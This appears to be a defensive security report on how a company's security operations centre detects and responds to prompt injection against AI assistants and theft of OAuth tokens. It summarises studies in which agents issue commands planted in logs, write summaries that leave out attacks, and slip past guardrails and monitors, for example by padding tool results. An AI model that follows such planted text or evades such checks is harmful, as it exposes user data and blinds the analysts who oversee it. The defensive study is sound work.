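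*SelfGrader* and *GuardrailAgent* (2026) also present jailbreak detectors that held up under adaptive attack. In the *GuardrailAgent* tests, replacing words with synonyms helped prompts evade a lookup of known attacks but made them easier for another part of the system to catch. The results are encouraging, but the developers designed their own tests, as did those behind most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke.

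*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed test is usually no harder to evade. It recommends combining signals that work in different ways, including some that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking more detectors didn't solve the problem. The two positions are compatible because classifiers trained on similar attacks tend to miss the same things. Rewording an email may get it past all of them, but it doesn't change the record that the email came from a stranger.

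### Better results from model developers

A company that develops both the model and its safeguards can do better than the published detectors did. Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome, its browser assistant, against an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. With Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards therefore stopped more than four in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, compared with about one in 20 for the old ones.

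Later models did better still. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards reduced the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, which would still matter to a company whose agents visit thousands of pages a day.

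These figures don't show how well text detection works by itself. TechFeed explains that Opus 5's safeguards combine probes that look for suspicious tool output with a classifier that blocks harmful tool calls, so some attacks may have passed the text check and failed later. Progress has also been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. A SOC that relies on a vendor's safeguards should therefore recheck the results whenever the model changes.

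### When the SOC's own assistant reads the logs

SOCs themselves increasingly use language models to summarise incidents, sort alerts and suggest responses. The models read logs, and attackers can write to many of those logs without breaking in. The log entry for a failed sign-in may include whatever someone typed as the username, and a web server typically logs the requested URL and the user-agent string sent by the visitor's software.

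Suppose Brennick's SOC has an assistant that summarises the night's alerts. An attacker probes the firm's customer website and enters a sentence in the username box telling AI assistants to overlook the attack. The website rejects the sign-in and logs the attempt, including the sentence. The next morning, the assistant reads the instruction in the same record as the evidence of the attack.

### Planted commands in cloud logs

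*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can run commands to fix them. The test used 32 logs and similar records containing planted instructions, plus ten harmless records. Eight models read each record five times under each of three sets of instructions, giving 160 attack trials per model for each set. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

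These are the results when the instructions told the model that it could investigate and fix problems:

| Model | Issued the planted command word for word | Issued any risky command | Noticed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% |
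| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% |

Planted instructions worked best when they looked like normal repair advice. In five trials each, GPT-4o always resisted one obvious attack but always followed a disguised one that cited an invented company procedure. In one attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from the planted command but issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

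Some of the risky commands were probably unrelated to the attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 issued them in 18% of the trials with harmless records, slightly more often than in the trials with planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none with harmless records, so the attacks probably influenced the risky commands it issued in 19.4% of the trials with planted instructions, even though it never copied a planted command. A SOC can use a model's warning as an alert, but should still check what the model did afterwards.

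Shah also ran the records through commercial guardrails, products that check text going into or out of a model. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Protect AI's open classifier flagged one attack and one harmless record. The AWS guardrail didn't inspect tool results, where the logs arrive. The guardrails did detect the same instructions when they appeared without log formatting. According to Shah, timestamps, service names and error messages make an instruction look like normal technical text to a classifier trained on more direct attacks.

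When Shah reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that its reward programme for security flaws didn't cover bypasses of its guardrails. A SOC therefore can't assume that a vendor will treat a missed injection as a flaw it has to fix.

Shah wrote the attack texts alone and gave the agents wider powers than many companies would. Several of the models are also now old, so the high rates for Llama and GPT-4o may not be a good guide to how a current product would perform. The guardrail result is probably more relevant, because a company can upgrade its model and keep the same guardrail.

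### Summaries that leave out the attack

An assistant without any tools can still mislead an analyst. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, act as a SOC analyst to classify log records, summarise them or recommend a response. For each of the 48 combinations of task, attack type and defence, they generated 200 artificial records and added injections to the 120 that described attacks.

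Plain orders to disregard earlier instructions never got a malicious record classified as harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note apparently from a senior SOC member, succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defences. The plain orders serve as a rough control because their failure shows that the model could recognise these records as malicious even with extra text in them.

Summarising was the most vulnerable task. Text that imitated the end of a log entry, followed by a false conclusion, corrupted 96% of the summaries when the model had no defences. The corrupted summaries left out the attack, understated it or concluded that nobody needed to act. They almost never called the record harmless outright, so a program that checked the assistant's output for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

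A summary is probably easier to corrupt than a classification because the model has to choose what to mention and how strongly to word it. An analyst who reads only the summary can't notice an omission, while someone can check a wrong classification against the original alert.

Pandey and Bhujang tested three defences. The table gives the average share of injections that succeeded, over all four types of attack:

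| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Marks around each field and a warning that its contents are untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% |
| The same, with suspicious phrases removed | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% |

Together, marked fields and fixed answers reduced the overall average from 26.6% to 11.8%. Fixed answers limit what the model can output, but an injection can still influence the model's choice among them. In classification tasks, false claims of authority worked 15% of the time with marked fields alone and 33% with both.

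The study used one small model and artificial logs, so the percentages won't apply directly to a commercial product. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research, which predicted that plain orders would work 92% of the time when it classified without defences, but the measured rate was zero. A SOC should therefore test its own assistant with harmless planted instructions, and retest it when the model changes.

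### Restricting what the SOC's assistant can do

The most effective remedy in *LogJack* was an instruction to investigate and report without carrying out any fixes. It reduced the rate of copied commands to zero for four models and below 2% for three more, but Llama 3.3 70B still copied them 30% of the time. An instruction is only more text in the model's context, so Shah recommends enforcing the limit in software. An agent that can only read logs can't change a server, even if it tries to follow a command injected into a log. For agents that need to make changes, Shah suggests approving reads automatically, blocking changes to access permissions, and asking a person before all other changes.

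*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) combines a filter on log content with a closed list of actions. The model can choose an action from the list but can't write its own commands. This resembles Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' action selector, except that here the model reads the untrusted text, so an injection could still make it choose the wrong action or none.

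Limiting what the assistant can do doesn't restore evidence that its summary leaves out. Pandey and Bhujang recommend showing the source of each piece of text, making the model cite the fields it relied on when it judges a record harmless, and treating its output on severe alerts as advice. At Brennick, the assistant could be allowed to comment on high-severity alerts but not close them, and the original record could always appear beside the summary.

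### Whether text detection is worth having

The case against text detectors is that an attacker can always change the wording. Willison argues that in security "a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless", because an attacker needs only one attack to succeed.

Phrase patterns are also best at catching plain orders, which GPT-4o mini ignored when classifying logs. The false claims of authority and invented procedures that fooled models look much more like office text. A detector could therefore steadily raise alerts about attacks that would have failed anyway, and its users might take those alerts as proof that it was protecting them.

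Willison's objection is strongest against a filter that a company relies on to stop every attack. A SOC can still benefit from a detector that misses many attacks, because one alert may be enough to start an investigation. If someone sends Brennick 20 different injections and the detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the chance of it missing all 20 is about one in a million. The detector's misses matter much more against an attacker who practises on a copy of it and then sends a single email that gets through.

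Crude attacks are also the kind with the most evidence on the public web. Nasr and colleagues broke four detectors but still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. That seems the better view, as long as the company doesn't give its assistants more freedom because a detector is running. Brennick would be worse off if it bought a detector and then decided it no longer needed a confirmation step for outgoing email.

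A six-person SOC can't read an alert for every suspicious email, and some of those alerts would be false alarms. It could instead add the detector's score to the risk score of the relevant mailbox or task and investigate when other evidence appears. Phrase patterns become more useful once an analyst has confirmed an attack, because attackers may reuse wording, as site owners often do on the public web. The SOC could then search Brennick's stored records for the confirmed text to find which other employees' assistants had read it.

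## Detecting an attack from what agents and credentials do

Behavioural detection looks for attacks in the record of what an agent or credential did, such as which files it opened, where its requests came from and where it sent data. However an attacker words an injection, an assistant can't leak Brennick's price list without opening the file and getting its contents out. Ruth Calder's assistant also sends files to outsiders in its normal work, so a behavioural rule can't rely on that act alone, and Brennick would have to set any numbers in the rule from its own records.

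### Departures from an integration's usual activity

An integration like Drift does much the same thing every day, so a SOC can compare each hour with the integration's own history:

```
each hour, for each integration:
    score = 0
    if it used an operation not seen in the past 30 days:    add 2
    if requests came from a network it has not used before:  add 2
    if it read over 5 times its usual maximum of records:    add 2
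    if it was active at an hour when it is normally idle:    add 1
    if score is 3 or more: raise an alert
```

This rule is mainly meant to detect stolen tokens. At Cloudflare, the Drift attacker's first session would have triggered it if the address was new and Drift had never before listed every type of Salesforce object. The volume condition alone would have fired too late to stop the export.

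False alarms are likely when a vendor changes hosting company or a customer switches on a new feature. The network condition would also have missed the Klue attack, which came from the vendor's own service. A patient thief can stay below every threshold. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes comparing many attributes with an account's own past, so that several small deviations add up, but it presents this case as an illustration, not a test result.

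The closest measurement for misused cloud credentials comes from the security company CrowdStrike. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, used 60 days of AWS activity logs from five organisations, with between 4.9 million and 38.5 million events each. A neural network learned from roughly the first 57 days which accounts normally use which resources, then flagged unusual events in the last three. A simpler set of rules did the same, and one expert graded everything that either method flagged. These are the totals for all five organisations:

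| Method | Alerts | No security risk | Low risk | Medium risk or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 3,358 | 3,282 | 75 | 1 |
| Neural network | 1,066 | 942 | 114 | 10 |

The neural network was clearly better than the rules, but 88% of its alerts were still harmless and fewer than one in 100 was of medium risk or higher. Seven of the ten alerts of medium risk or higher came from a single organisation. Nobody reviewed the events that neither method flagged, so the share of attacks caught is unknown. The network also missed the one medium-risk event that the rules found. Someone had deleted a storage area by hand, and the network treated the deletion as routine because the same account had just used that storage area several times.

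A system that learns what is normal can also learn an attacker's behaviour as normal if the attacker is already active. Nandan and colleagues reduced this risk by training the network to treat certain warning signs, such as access-denied errors, as unusual however often they appeared in the training data.

Much of the public guidance on stolen OAuth tokens is vendors' advice. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) lists what the company looks for in its customers' AWS alerts, such as unusual API calls, access from unexpected regions and signs of data theft, but gives no detection or false-positive rates.

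### Outside content, then sensitive data, then a message out

A stolen token often comes with a new network address. A hijacked assistant uses its normal servers, so a rule for it has to look at the order of its actions instead:

```
within one task:
    A: the agent reads content that an outsider could have written
    B: after A, it opens a document marked as sensitive
    C: after B, it sends anything to an outside address
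    if A, B and C all happen: raise an alert
```

In the attack on Ruth's assistant, the assistant read 14 messages (A) at 11:05:08, opened the price list at 11:05:36, and emailed it out at 11:06:02. The alert would therefore come just as the email left, unless the software held outgoing mail until the check finished.

The rule would also fire when the assistant reads a customer's request and replies with a document marked as sensitive. If each of Brennick's 400 employees had one such task a week, the SOC would get 80 false alerts every working day. Marking fewer documents as sensitive would reduce that number, but the SOC would miss thefts of unmarked documents.

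*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a more thorough version, NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's log after the fact. A policy file lists the tools that bring in outside content and the tools that can do damage, and NeuroTaint looks for content from the first group that influenced a call to a tool in the second group. It is meant to trace this influence even when the model has paraphrased the text or the injection has been dormant since an earlier session. The simple rule misses dormant injections because it examines one task at a time.

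The same idea can work on a developer's laptop. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a credential, puts it in an archive and uploads the archive to a permitted site. Each step can pass a check on its own. The paper's system, Argus, marks any program in the agent's session that opens a sensitive file, along with any files that program writes and any programs it starts. Argus checks uploads by marked programs a second time, even if the site is permitted. The agent becomes marked once it receives the output of a marked command, and the mark lasts for the rest of the session, so one legitimate password read could lead to many extra checks.

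An attacker can also leak data a few characters at a time. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that a four-character fragment looks harmless, and recommends correlating several requests and tracking where the data came from. The sequence rule would still fire on a fragment because it counts any message to an outside address, but a volume-based rule probably wouldn't. However, the sequence rule works only if the log records the data leaving. In EchoLeak, the data left when the user's browser loaded an image in Copilot's answer, so a log of tool calls would not have contained step C.

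### When Ruth did ask for the price list

Suppose Ruth had instead asked the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the current price list to Halden Foods, an existing customer. The assistant reads the same 14 messages, opens the same file and emails it out, so the rule fires again. The SOC needs further evidence to tell the two cases apart:

| Evidence | The attack | Ruth's request |
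|---|---|---|
| What Ruth typed | A request for a summary | A request for a summary and for the list to go to Halden Foods |
| Where the recipient's address came from | One of the 14 messages and nowhere else | Brennick's customer records, where it had been for months |
| The assistant's final answer | No mention of the email | A note that it sent the list |
| Ruth's recollection | She knows nothing about it | She remembers asking |

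The assistant's final answer is the weakest of these, because an injection could influence it and a harmless assistant might leave the email out.

What Ruth typed is much stronger evidence, but it isn't enough alone. One of the messages could claim that Halden Foods has a new purchasing address. Ruth's request would then account for the email, and only the source of the address would reveal the attack. A better rule checks both:

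```
if A, B and C all happen:
    if the user asked for this document to go to this recipient
    and the address was in the request or in the customer
        records before the task began:
        record it without an alert
    otherwise: raise an alert
```

Some requests, such as "deal with this morning's customer requests", let the content of an email determine what the agent does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tasks where untrusted content has to drive an action as the deepest open problem in this area. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve the action, which again depends on the user's attention. The SOC can probably get the best remaining evidence by phoning the customer on a number that Brennick already had.

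### Measured detection of hijacked agents

Software can easily compare two addresses, but deciding whether Ruth asked for an action takes judgement. The AlignmentCheck monitor uses a language model to decide. Abbasi and colleagues compared it with detectors trained to recognise hijacked sessions without using the request. Their main test data came from AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial agent sessions involving email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. The test used 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, 225 of them designed to look suspicious. The last column assumes that 20 of every 1,000 sessions are hijacked.

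| What the detector uses | Hijacked sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general measures, such as the number of tool calls | 80% | 28% | 294 |
| The same measures and a count for each tool | 77% | 19% | 203 |
| The same measures and the order of the tool calls | 68% | 4.5% | 58 |
| The user's request and the agent's actions (AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B) | 85% | 22% | 233 |

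The detector that used the order of the calls had by far the fewest false alarms, though only about 14 of its 58 alerts would be real. It also relied on the agent's tools being in its training data. When the researchers hid every tool name, as if all the tools were new, it flagged 74% of harmless sessions. Connecting Brennick's assistant to a new booking system could therefore cause many false alerts. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this problem, keeping the false-positive rate at 7% or below.

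An attacker might also defeat these detectors without changing what the agent does. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tend to have short tool results, and the detectors had learned to rely on this. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text cut the share of attacks caught from 77% to 3% for the detector that counted tools, and from 68% to zero for the one that used their order. The researchers didn't test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent. AlignmentCheck doesn't read tool results, so padding them doesn't change its input.

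Monitoring actions mostly reveals attacks that work. In AgentDojo, the other benchmark in the study, AlignmentCheck flagged only 21% of 4,987 sessions with unsuccessful attacks when it ran on Llama, and 6% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. This keeps alerts down, but gives the SOC little warning from an attacker's early attempts.

### Failed calls

Failed tool calls, which David C recommends monitoring, may provide some of that warning. When a model ignores an injection, it makes no call, so a failed call can mean that the model followed the injection and only an access control stopped it. For example, Brennick's assistant might try to open the payroll folder, which Ruth has no permission to read.

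```
each hour, for each agent and each credential:
    count the calls refused for lack of permission
    if there are at least 5
    and they concern at least 3 different resources
    and they do not repeat at a fixed interval:
        raise an alert, with whatever the agent read beforehand
```

The rule also applies to attackers with a stolen token, who may not know what it permits and have to find out by trying. Attackers who use AI agents can be especially noisy. In one experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a group of attacking agents sent 90 export requests to an address that didn't exist. A SOC would need to count calls like these separately, because they fail for a different reason.

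The condition about fixed intervals excludes automated services that start failing on a regular schedule after someone changes their settings, a case that *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* lists. Coding agents are harder to exclude because they routinely try one blocked method after another. The rule misses attackers who practise on a separate copy of the assistant or succeed on their first attempt. It would also have missed the invalid token that someone tried at Cloudflare three days before the first Drift login, because that was a single failure. David C gives no figures for how often failed calls precede a successful attack, so the suggestion is plausible but untested.

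### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken or canary, is a fake key or password that alerts the SOC when somebody tries to use it. The rule is short because no legitimate process should need the decoy:

```
if anyone presents a decoy credential:
    raise a high-severity alert, with the source of the attempt
    and the place where the SOC planted the decoy
```

If Brennick plants a different decoy in each configuration file and setup guide, an alert also shows which file or guide leaked. The Drift attacker searched stolen support tickets for AWS keys, so a decoy key in a ticket could have exposed the theft if the attacker had tried to use it.

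Where the decoy sits makes a big difference. Ghifiardi had a small AI model attack a test service that leaked a real key on a debugging page and had decoys elsewhere. The model took the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model under three conditions:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the model stole the records | Sessions in which it used the decoy |
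|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | No decoy present |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | No decoy present |
| Contains a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft, while the decoy revealed who was attacking. The 95% detection rate is probably higher than it would be in real attacks, because the instructions told the model which pages to visit.

The same experiments showed that a legitimate agent can set off the alarm. In one run, an agent that already had the correct key looked at the debugging page and used the key it found there instead. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the decoy but did not use it. The 60 sessions included no harmless agents, so they cannot be used to estimate a false-positive rate. Ghifiardi recommends treating use of a decoy as strong evidence, but not proof, when AI agents are among the legitimate users. A company's own secret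 scanner could also cause false alarms if it tests whether the keys it finds still work.

Defenders can also put decoys in an agent's context, next to the real credentials. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) calculate that an attacker who leaks one credential at random from *m* real credentials and *k* decoys has a *k*/(*m* + *k*) chance of picking a decoy. Four decoys beside one real key therefore give an 80% chance. The SOC's actual chance of detection is slightly lower because its software may fail to recognise a leaked decoy. That chance can fall to zero if something in the context shows which key is real, such as a label naming the database it opens.

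In a small set of scenarios, their decoy detector caught every leak without a false alarm. They also trained a detector on the internal activity of an open model, Qwen-7B, to recognise attempts to obtain credentials before the model wrote anything. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, while searching the model's output for the credential wrongly flagged 8%. The trained detector requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial assistants.

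Attackers can also look for decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI attack tool that recognised 97% of open-source honeypots (entire decoy systems) when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and 19% without those instructions. Decoy credentials would also have missed the attack on Ruth's assistant, because the assistant needed only its own token.

### New consent grants and wider scopes

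When an employee approves a malicious application, the token is genuine, so the approval itself is the best early sign. Graeber, in *ChatGPT in your inbox?*, proposes a rule for Microsoft's directory service that is designed to produce few alerts:

```
on each new consent record:
    if the person who consented is not an administrator
    and the application is new to the company
    and it belongs to neither the company nor Microsoft
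    and it can read mail, files, chats or calendars:
        raise an alert
```

Graeber tests the rule on a case in which a user lets ChatGPT read their mail. The application belongs to OpenAI and the case is harmless, but the rule fires as it would for an attacker's application. The log shows who owns the application, what it can read and where the user connected from, but not whether someone talked the user into approving it, so an analyst has to ask the user.

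Such alerts are common. Fishbein saw them for ChatGPT at several of Intezer's customers, and most were benign. Elastic labels its similar rule, *Entra ID Illicit Consent Grant via Registered Application*, as medium noise. Neither Graeber nor Elastic gives a measured false-positive rate. According to Graeber, Microsoft's default policy now stops ordinary users from approving the permissions attackers most often abuse, so the rule matters most at companies with looser settings.

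The conditions that limit the number of alerts also cause the rule to miss some attacks. If an attacker tricks five Brennick employees into approving the same application, only the first approval raises an alert, because the application is no longer new after that. The analyst who handles that alert should therefore check who else has approved the application. The rule also excludes administrators and any application registered inside the company, which an attacker could create from a compromised account. It could not have detected the Drift thefts, because the customers had approved Drift long before.

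An application that is already approved can also ask for more access. Graeber's rule checks only users' first approvals, but the log records the old and new permissions together, so a second rule can compare them:

```
if an approved application gains permission to read mail,
files, chats or calendars, or to send mail:
    raise an alert
```

This would catch a meeting note-taking app that starts requesting access to the whole mailbox, but it would also raise an alert whenever a vendor adds a legitimate feature that needs more access.

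### Agents started without permission prompts

Coding agents normally ask the developer before they run a command or edit a file, but most have an option to skip these questions. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* looks for this option when Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Copilot or OpenCode starts. Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated* does much the same on Linux. In outline:

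```
when a coding agent starts:
    if its command line switches off permission prompts:
        if the machine is an approved, isolated test system:
            record it without an alert
        otherwise: raise a medium-severity alert
```

The rule detects an exposure, because an agent in this mode will carry out an injected command without asking for approval. Fishbein found that every example Intezer examined came from legitimate developer work, and reports that agents in this mode were also the largest source of false positives. Elastic lists automated test systems without internet access as a typical harmless case and suggests exceptions for particular machines or groups of users, but it provides no measured rates.

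Because the rule checks the command line, it could miss an agent whose settings file switches the prompts off, or a new product that isn't on its list. It also produces a separate alert each time an agent starts, so a developer who always runs agents this way would create several alerts a day. A SOC could raise one alert for the developer's manager to resolve, then use later starts only to increase the machine's risk score.

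### Whether to silence old rules for coding agents

Coding agents also trigger many endpoint rules that SOCs wrote to catch human attackers. Fishbein recommends tuning the noisiest of these rules first, which she considers more valuable for most SOCs than adding any new detection. She argues that analysts who treat every agent action as a possible intrusion will become exhausted and miss the tunnel or password dump that matters.

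Sophos agrees that some rules need tuning but argues that others should keep firing, because what they catch is "risky whether a human or an agent initiated it". In one case, Claude was running without permission prompts on a customer's machine. It closed the browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the credentials saved in Windows. Sophos says this would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call, though it doesn't describe the activity as an attack.

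Elastic similarly advises SOCs not to close alerts about tunnels, or about programs that restart themselves, just because Claude or Cursor started them.

The disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Fishbein doesn't propose ignoring agents altogether, and she also wants SOCs to search for tunnels and disabled permission prompts. One of her figures supports Sophos's position. It concerns a rule for detecting ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to paste in a harmful command. Only 37% of the rule's AI-related alerts were benign, a far smaller share than for the noisiest rules. The rule fired on agents running without permission prompts, so silencing it for agents would have hidden a real exposure.

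The simplest way to reduce the noise is to ignore any command that a coding agent starts. This would give an attacker cover:

1. A developer's agent reads a web page or tool result containing an injection.
2. The agent follows it and runs a command that collects saved passwords.
3. The endpoint software records the agent as the program that started the command.
4. The exemption applies, and the SOC gets no alert.

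An attacker who has broken into a laptop could also use the developer's own agent to carry out the attack. Elastic reports two cases that a blanket exemption for coding agents would have hidden, although it doesn't establish that an attacker caused either. In one, a Cursor session tried to dump a Mac's password store and extract OAuth credentials. In the other, Claude Code downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection and tried to remove the mark that makes macOS check downloaded files.

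Behaviour alone also can't show which programs should be exempt. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested an agent alongside a "behavioural twin", a program that ran the same script with the same pattern of connections but contacted a different service. Rules based only on behaviour could only flag both or neither. The paper concludes that whether a tool is authorised depends on its identity and the company's policy.

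Narrower tuning exempts a particular action by a particular program. Claude Code, for example, reads its own login token from the Mac's password store, which Elastic notes is documented behaviour. Brennick could allow that and nothing else:

```
ignore a read of the password store only if:
    a validly signed copy of Claude Code started the command
    and the command reads only Claude Code's own entry
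    and the machine belongs to a registered developer
    and someone has renewed this exception in the past 90 days
otherwise: raise the alert
```

A dump of the whole password store would still raise an alert. The signature check prevents malware from qualifying by copying the program's filename. The exception has a renewal date because Dhananjeyan and U found that people rarely remove exclusions they have added. The exception covers only the read, so other rules should still fire if the token then leaves the machine.

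Many agent actions are too varied for exceptions this exact, so Elastic keeps a low-level record of every program an agent starts and uses it as background until something more serious appears, such as a stolen secret or a tunnel. A SOC can also test each exception on records of past attacks before adding it. The attack in which Cursor's agent sent out the credentials from its configuration file would be a good test, because an exception that hides it is too broad.

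## Responding to an incident

Once an alert looks real, the SOC has to stop the attack, find out how far it went, remove its cause and get people working again. Many SOCs have practised this for ransomware and hijacked accounts. Consultants writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, believe very few have a written procedure for what to do when they learn that an attacker has been exploiting a live AI assistant through prompt injection for three weeks. They point out that the usual procedures assume that software behaves predictably, that a patch can fix its flaws, and that the evidence is in system logs and disk images.

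The order of response is the same for both kinds of attack, but the work at each step differs:

| Step | Credential abuse | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Look for requests that the application's own records don't explain | Compare the agent's actions with the user's request |
| Contain | Revoke the tokens and block the integration | Pause the agent or withdraw its tools |
| Scope | List what the thief read and every secret in it | Find the source text and every agent that read it |
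| Remove | Replace the stolen credential and the exposed secrets | Delete the text from inboxes, files, indexes and memory |
| Recover | Reconnect after the vendor has shut the intruder out | Restore the tools in stages |
| Learn | Narrow the scopes and remove unused integrations | Limit the tools and add a rule for the route the attacker used |

If an injected agent leaks a password, the SOC has to do the work in both columns.

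### Confirming the attack and judging its severity

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises classifying a report first, and a report can have more than one class, such as prompt injection and data exposure. Analysts then judge severity by whether sensitive data leaked, whether the assistant changed any records or permissions, and whether the system is down or running up unexpected costs. They also check whether the incident is still going on and how broad the assistant's permissions are. The loss so far can be a poor guide to severity, because an assistant that has leaked only a price list may still be able to email out every file its user can open.

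An analyst who repeats a request to confirm an injection can easily fail to reproduce it, because the model's output varies and new mail, an edited web page or a model update may have changed the conditions. If an injection works 5% of the time, 20 replays have a 36% chance of never showing it, and the SOC would need 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A harmless replay is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and the original records matter more. Any replay should run in a safe copy of the assistant, or it may repeat the leak.

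### Revoking tokens and replacing secrets

The SOC should revoke the refresh token first, but access tokens already issued may keep working. Some services check every access token with the authorization server, so revocation takes effect at once. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept it until it expires. If Brennick revoked its assistant's refresh token at 14:00 and the last one-hour access token was issued at 13:55, a thief with that token could keep reading mail until 14:55. The mail provider may be able to end this access sooner by blocking the application entirely. Whether or not it does, the SOC should search the logs again after 14:55.

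The attacker may also have the application's own secret, which only the vendor can replace. If Ruth Calder reconnects her assistant while the attacker is still in the vendor's systems, the attacker can copy the new tokens too. Brennick should keep the assistant disconnected until the vendor confirms that it has removed the attacker and replaced the secret.

Revoking one integration's tokens may not be enough. In the Drift campaign, the Salesforce tokens were revoked en masse eight days before Google confirmed that Drift Email tokens had also been compromised. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to list every integration in Drift's settings and replace the credentials for each. After replacing a credential, the SOC should check that the old one no longer works. Cline skipped or failed this check when it deleted the wrong publishing token, and eight days later someone used the token it should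 have deleted.

As at Cloudflare, the longest job may be finding the secrets in the stolen data. Larsen and colleagues suggest searching for these:

- "AKIA", which begins the identifiers of long-term AWS access keys
- Snowflake's name and web domain
- the words "password", "secret" and "key"
- the addresses of the company's own login pages

They also recommend scanning programs such as TruffleHog. Neither method will reliably find a password that a customer wrote in an ordinary sentence, so somebody may have to read the most sensitive records. It makes sense to first replace the secrets that work from anywhere on the internet, since the thief can use those immediately. Replacing a key can break the systems that depend on it, but the thief still has a working key while the SOC waits for a convenient time.

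The vendor may hold evidence that the customer lacks. Larsen and colleagues told Drift victims to open a support case with Salesforce to get the attacker's exact queries. Brennick would need to ask its assistant's vendor when the intruder first had access, which tokens they could reach and which network addresses they used. It shouldn't treat a reassuring first answer as final, because Context.ai took about a month to realise that its intruder had probably taken users' tokens. Revoking tokens on suspicion is often less disruptive than waiting. If each of Brennick's 400 employees needs a minute to reconnect, that takes less than seven hours of staff time in total.

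### Why a new password may achieve nothing

Resetting the user's password is the standard response to a hijacked account, but a stolen refresh token can still work after the reset, and a hostile email can remain in the inbox. The reset can do harm if the SOC then closes the case while either remains. It is still worth doing when an attacker may have the password or has taken over the whole account, as happened at Vercel. Larsen and colleagues recommend that Drift customers reset passwords as well as revoke the tokens.

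### Pausing the agent without losing the evidence

The quickest way to contain an agent after a prompt injection is to pause it or withdraw the tools that can do damage. The best choice depends on how the application works. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open, recommends resetting the memory if the application has one, quarantining the source if it retrieves documents, and disabling the tools if it is an agent. Brennick's assistant has a memory, retrieves documents and acts as an agent, so it may need all three measures.

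Some of these measures destroy evidence. Resetting the memory, for example, could delete the only copy of the text that caused the incident. The coalition therefore recommends copying the evidence before containment. The SOC should save the full context, the model's raw output, the tool calls and their results, the stored memory, and the versions of the model and its instructions. If copying would take a long time, pausing the agent first is better, provided that the pause preserves the session, which an analyst should check in advance.

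### Finding every copy of the text

The hostile text may have reached other people at the company. Analysts can search stored records for its hash, but that finds only exact copies, so they should also search for distinctive phrases, the sender and the address that received the data. If the text came from a shared document, every assistant that retrieved the document could have followed the instructions in it. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for "sinkhole" documents, which dominate search results across unrelated sessions.

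Deleting a document that contains injected instructions may leave working copies behind. Many applications search documents through an index that stores pieces of their text with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each piece. If the index hasn't been updated, an assistant may still retrieve the deleted document from it. The SOC has to have the document's entries removed from the index, then run a search to confirm that they are gone. It should also look for copies that the assistant made, for example by quoting the instructions in a summary that someone saved to a shared folder.

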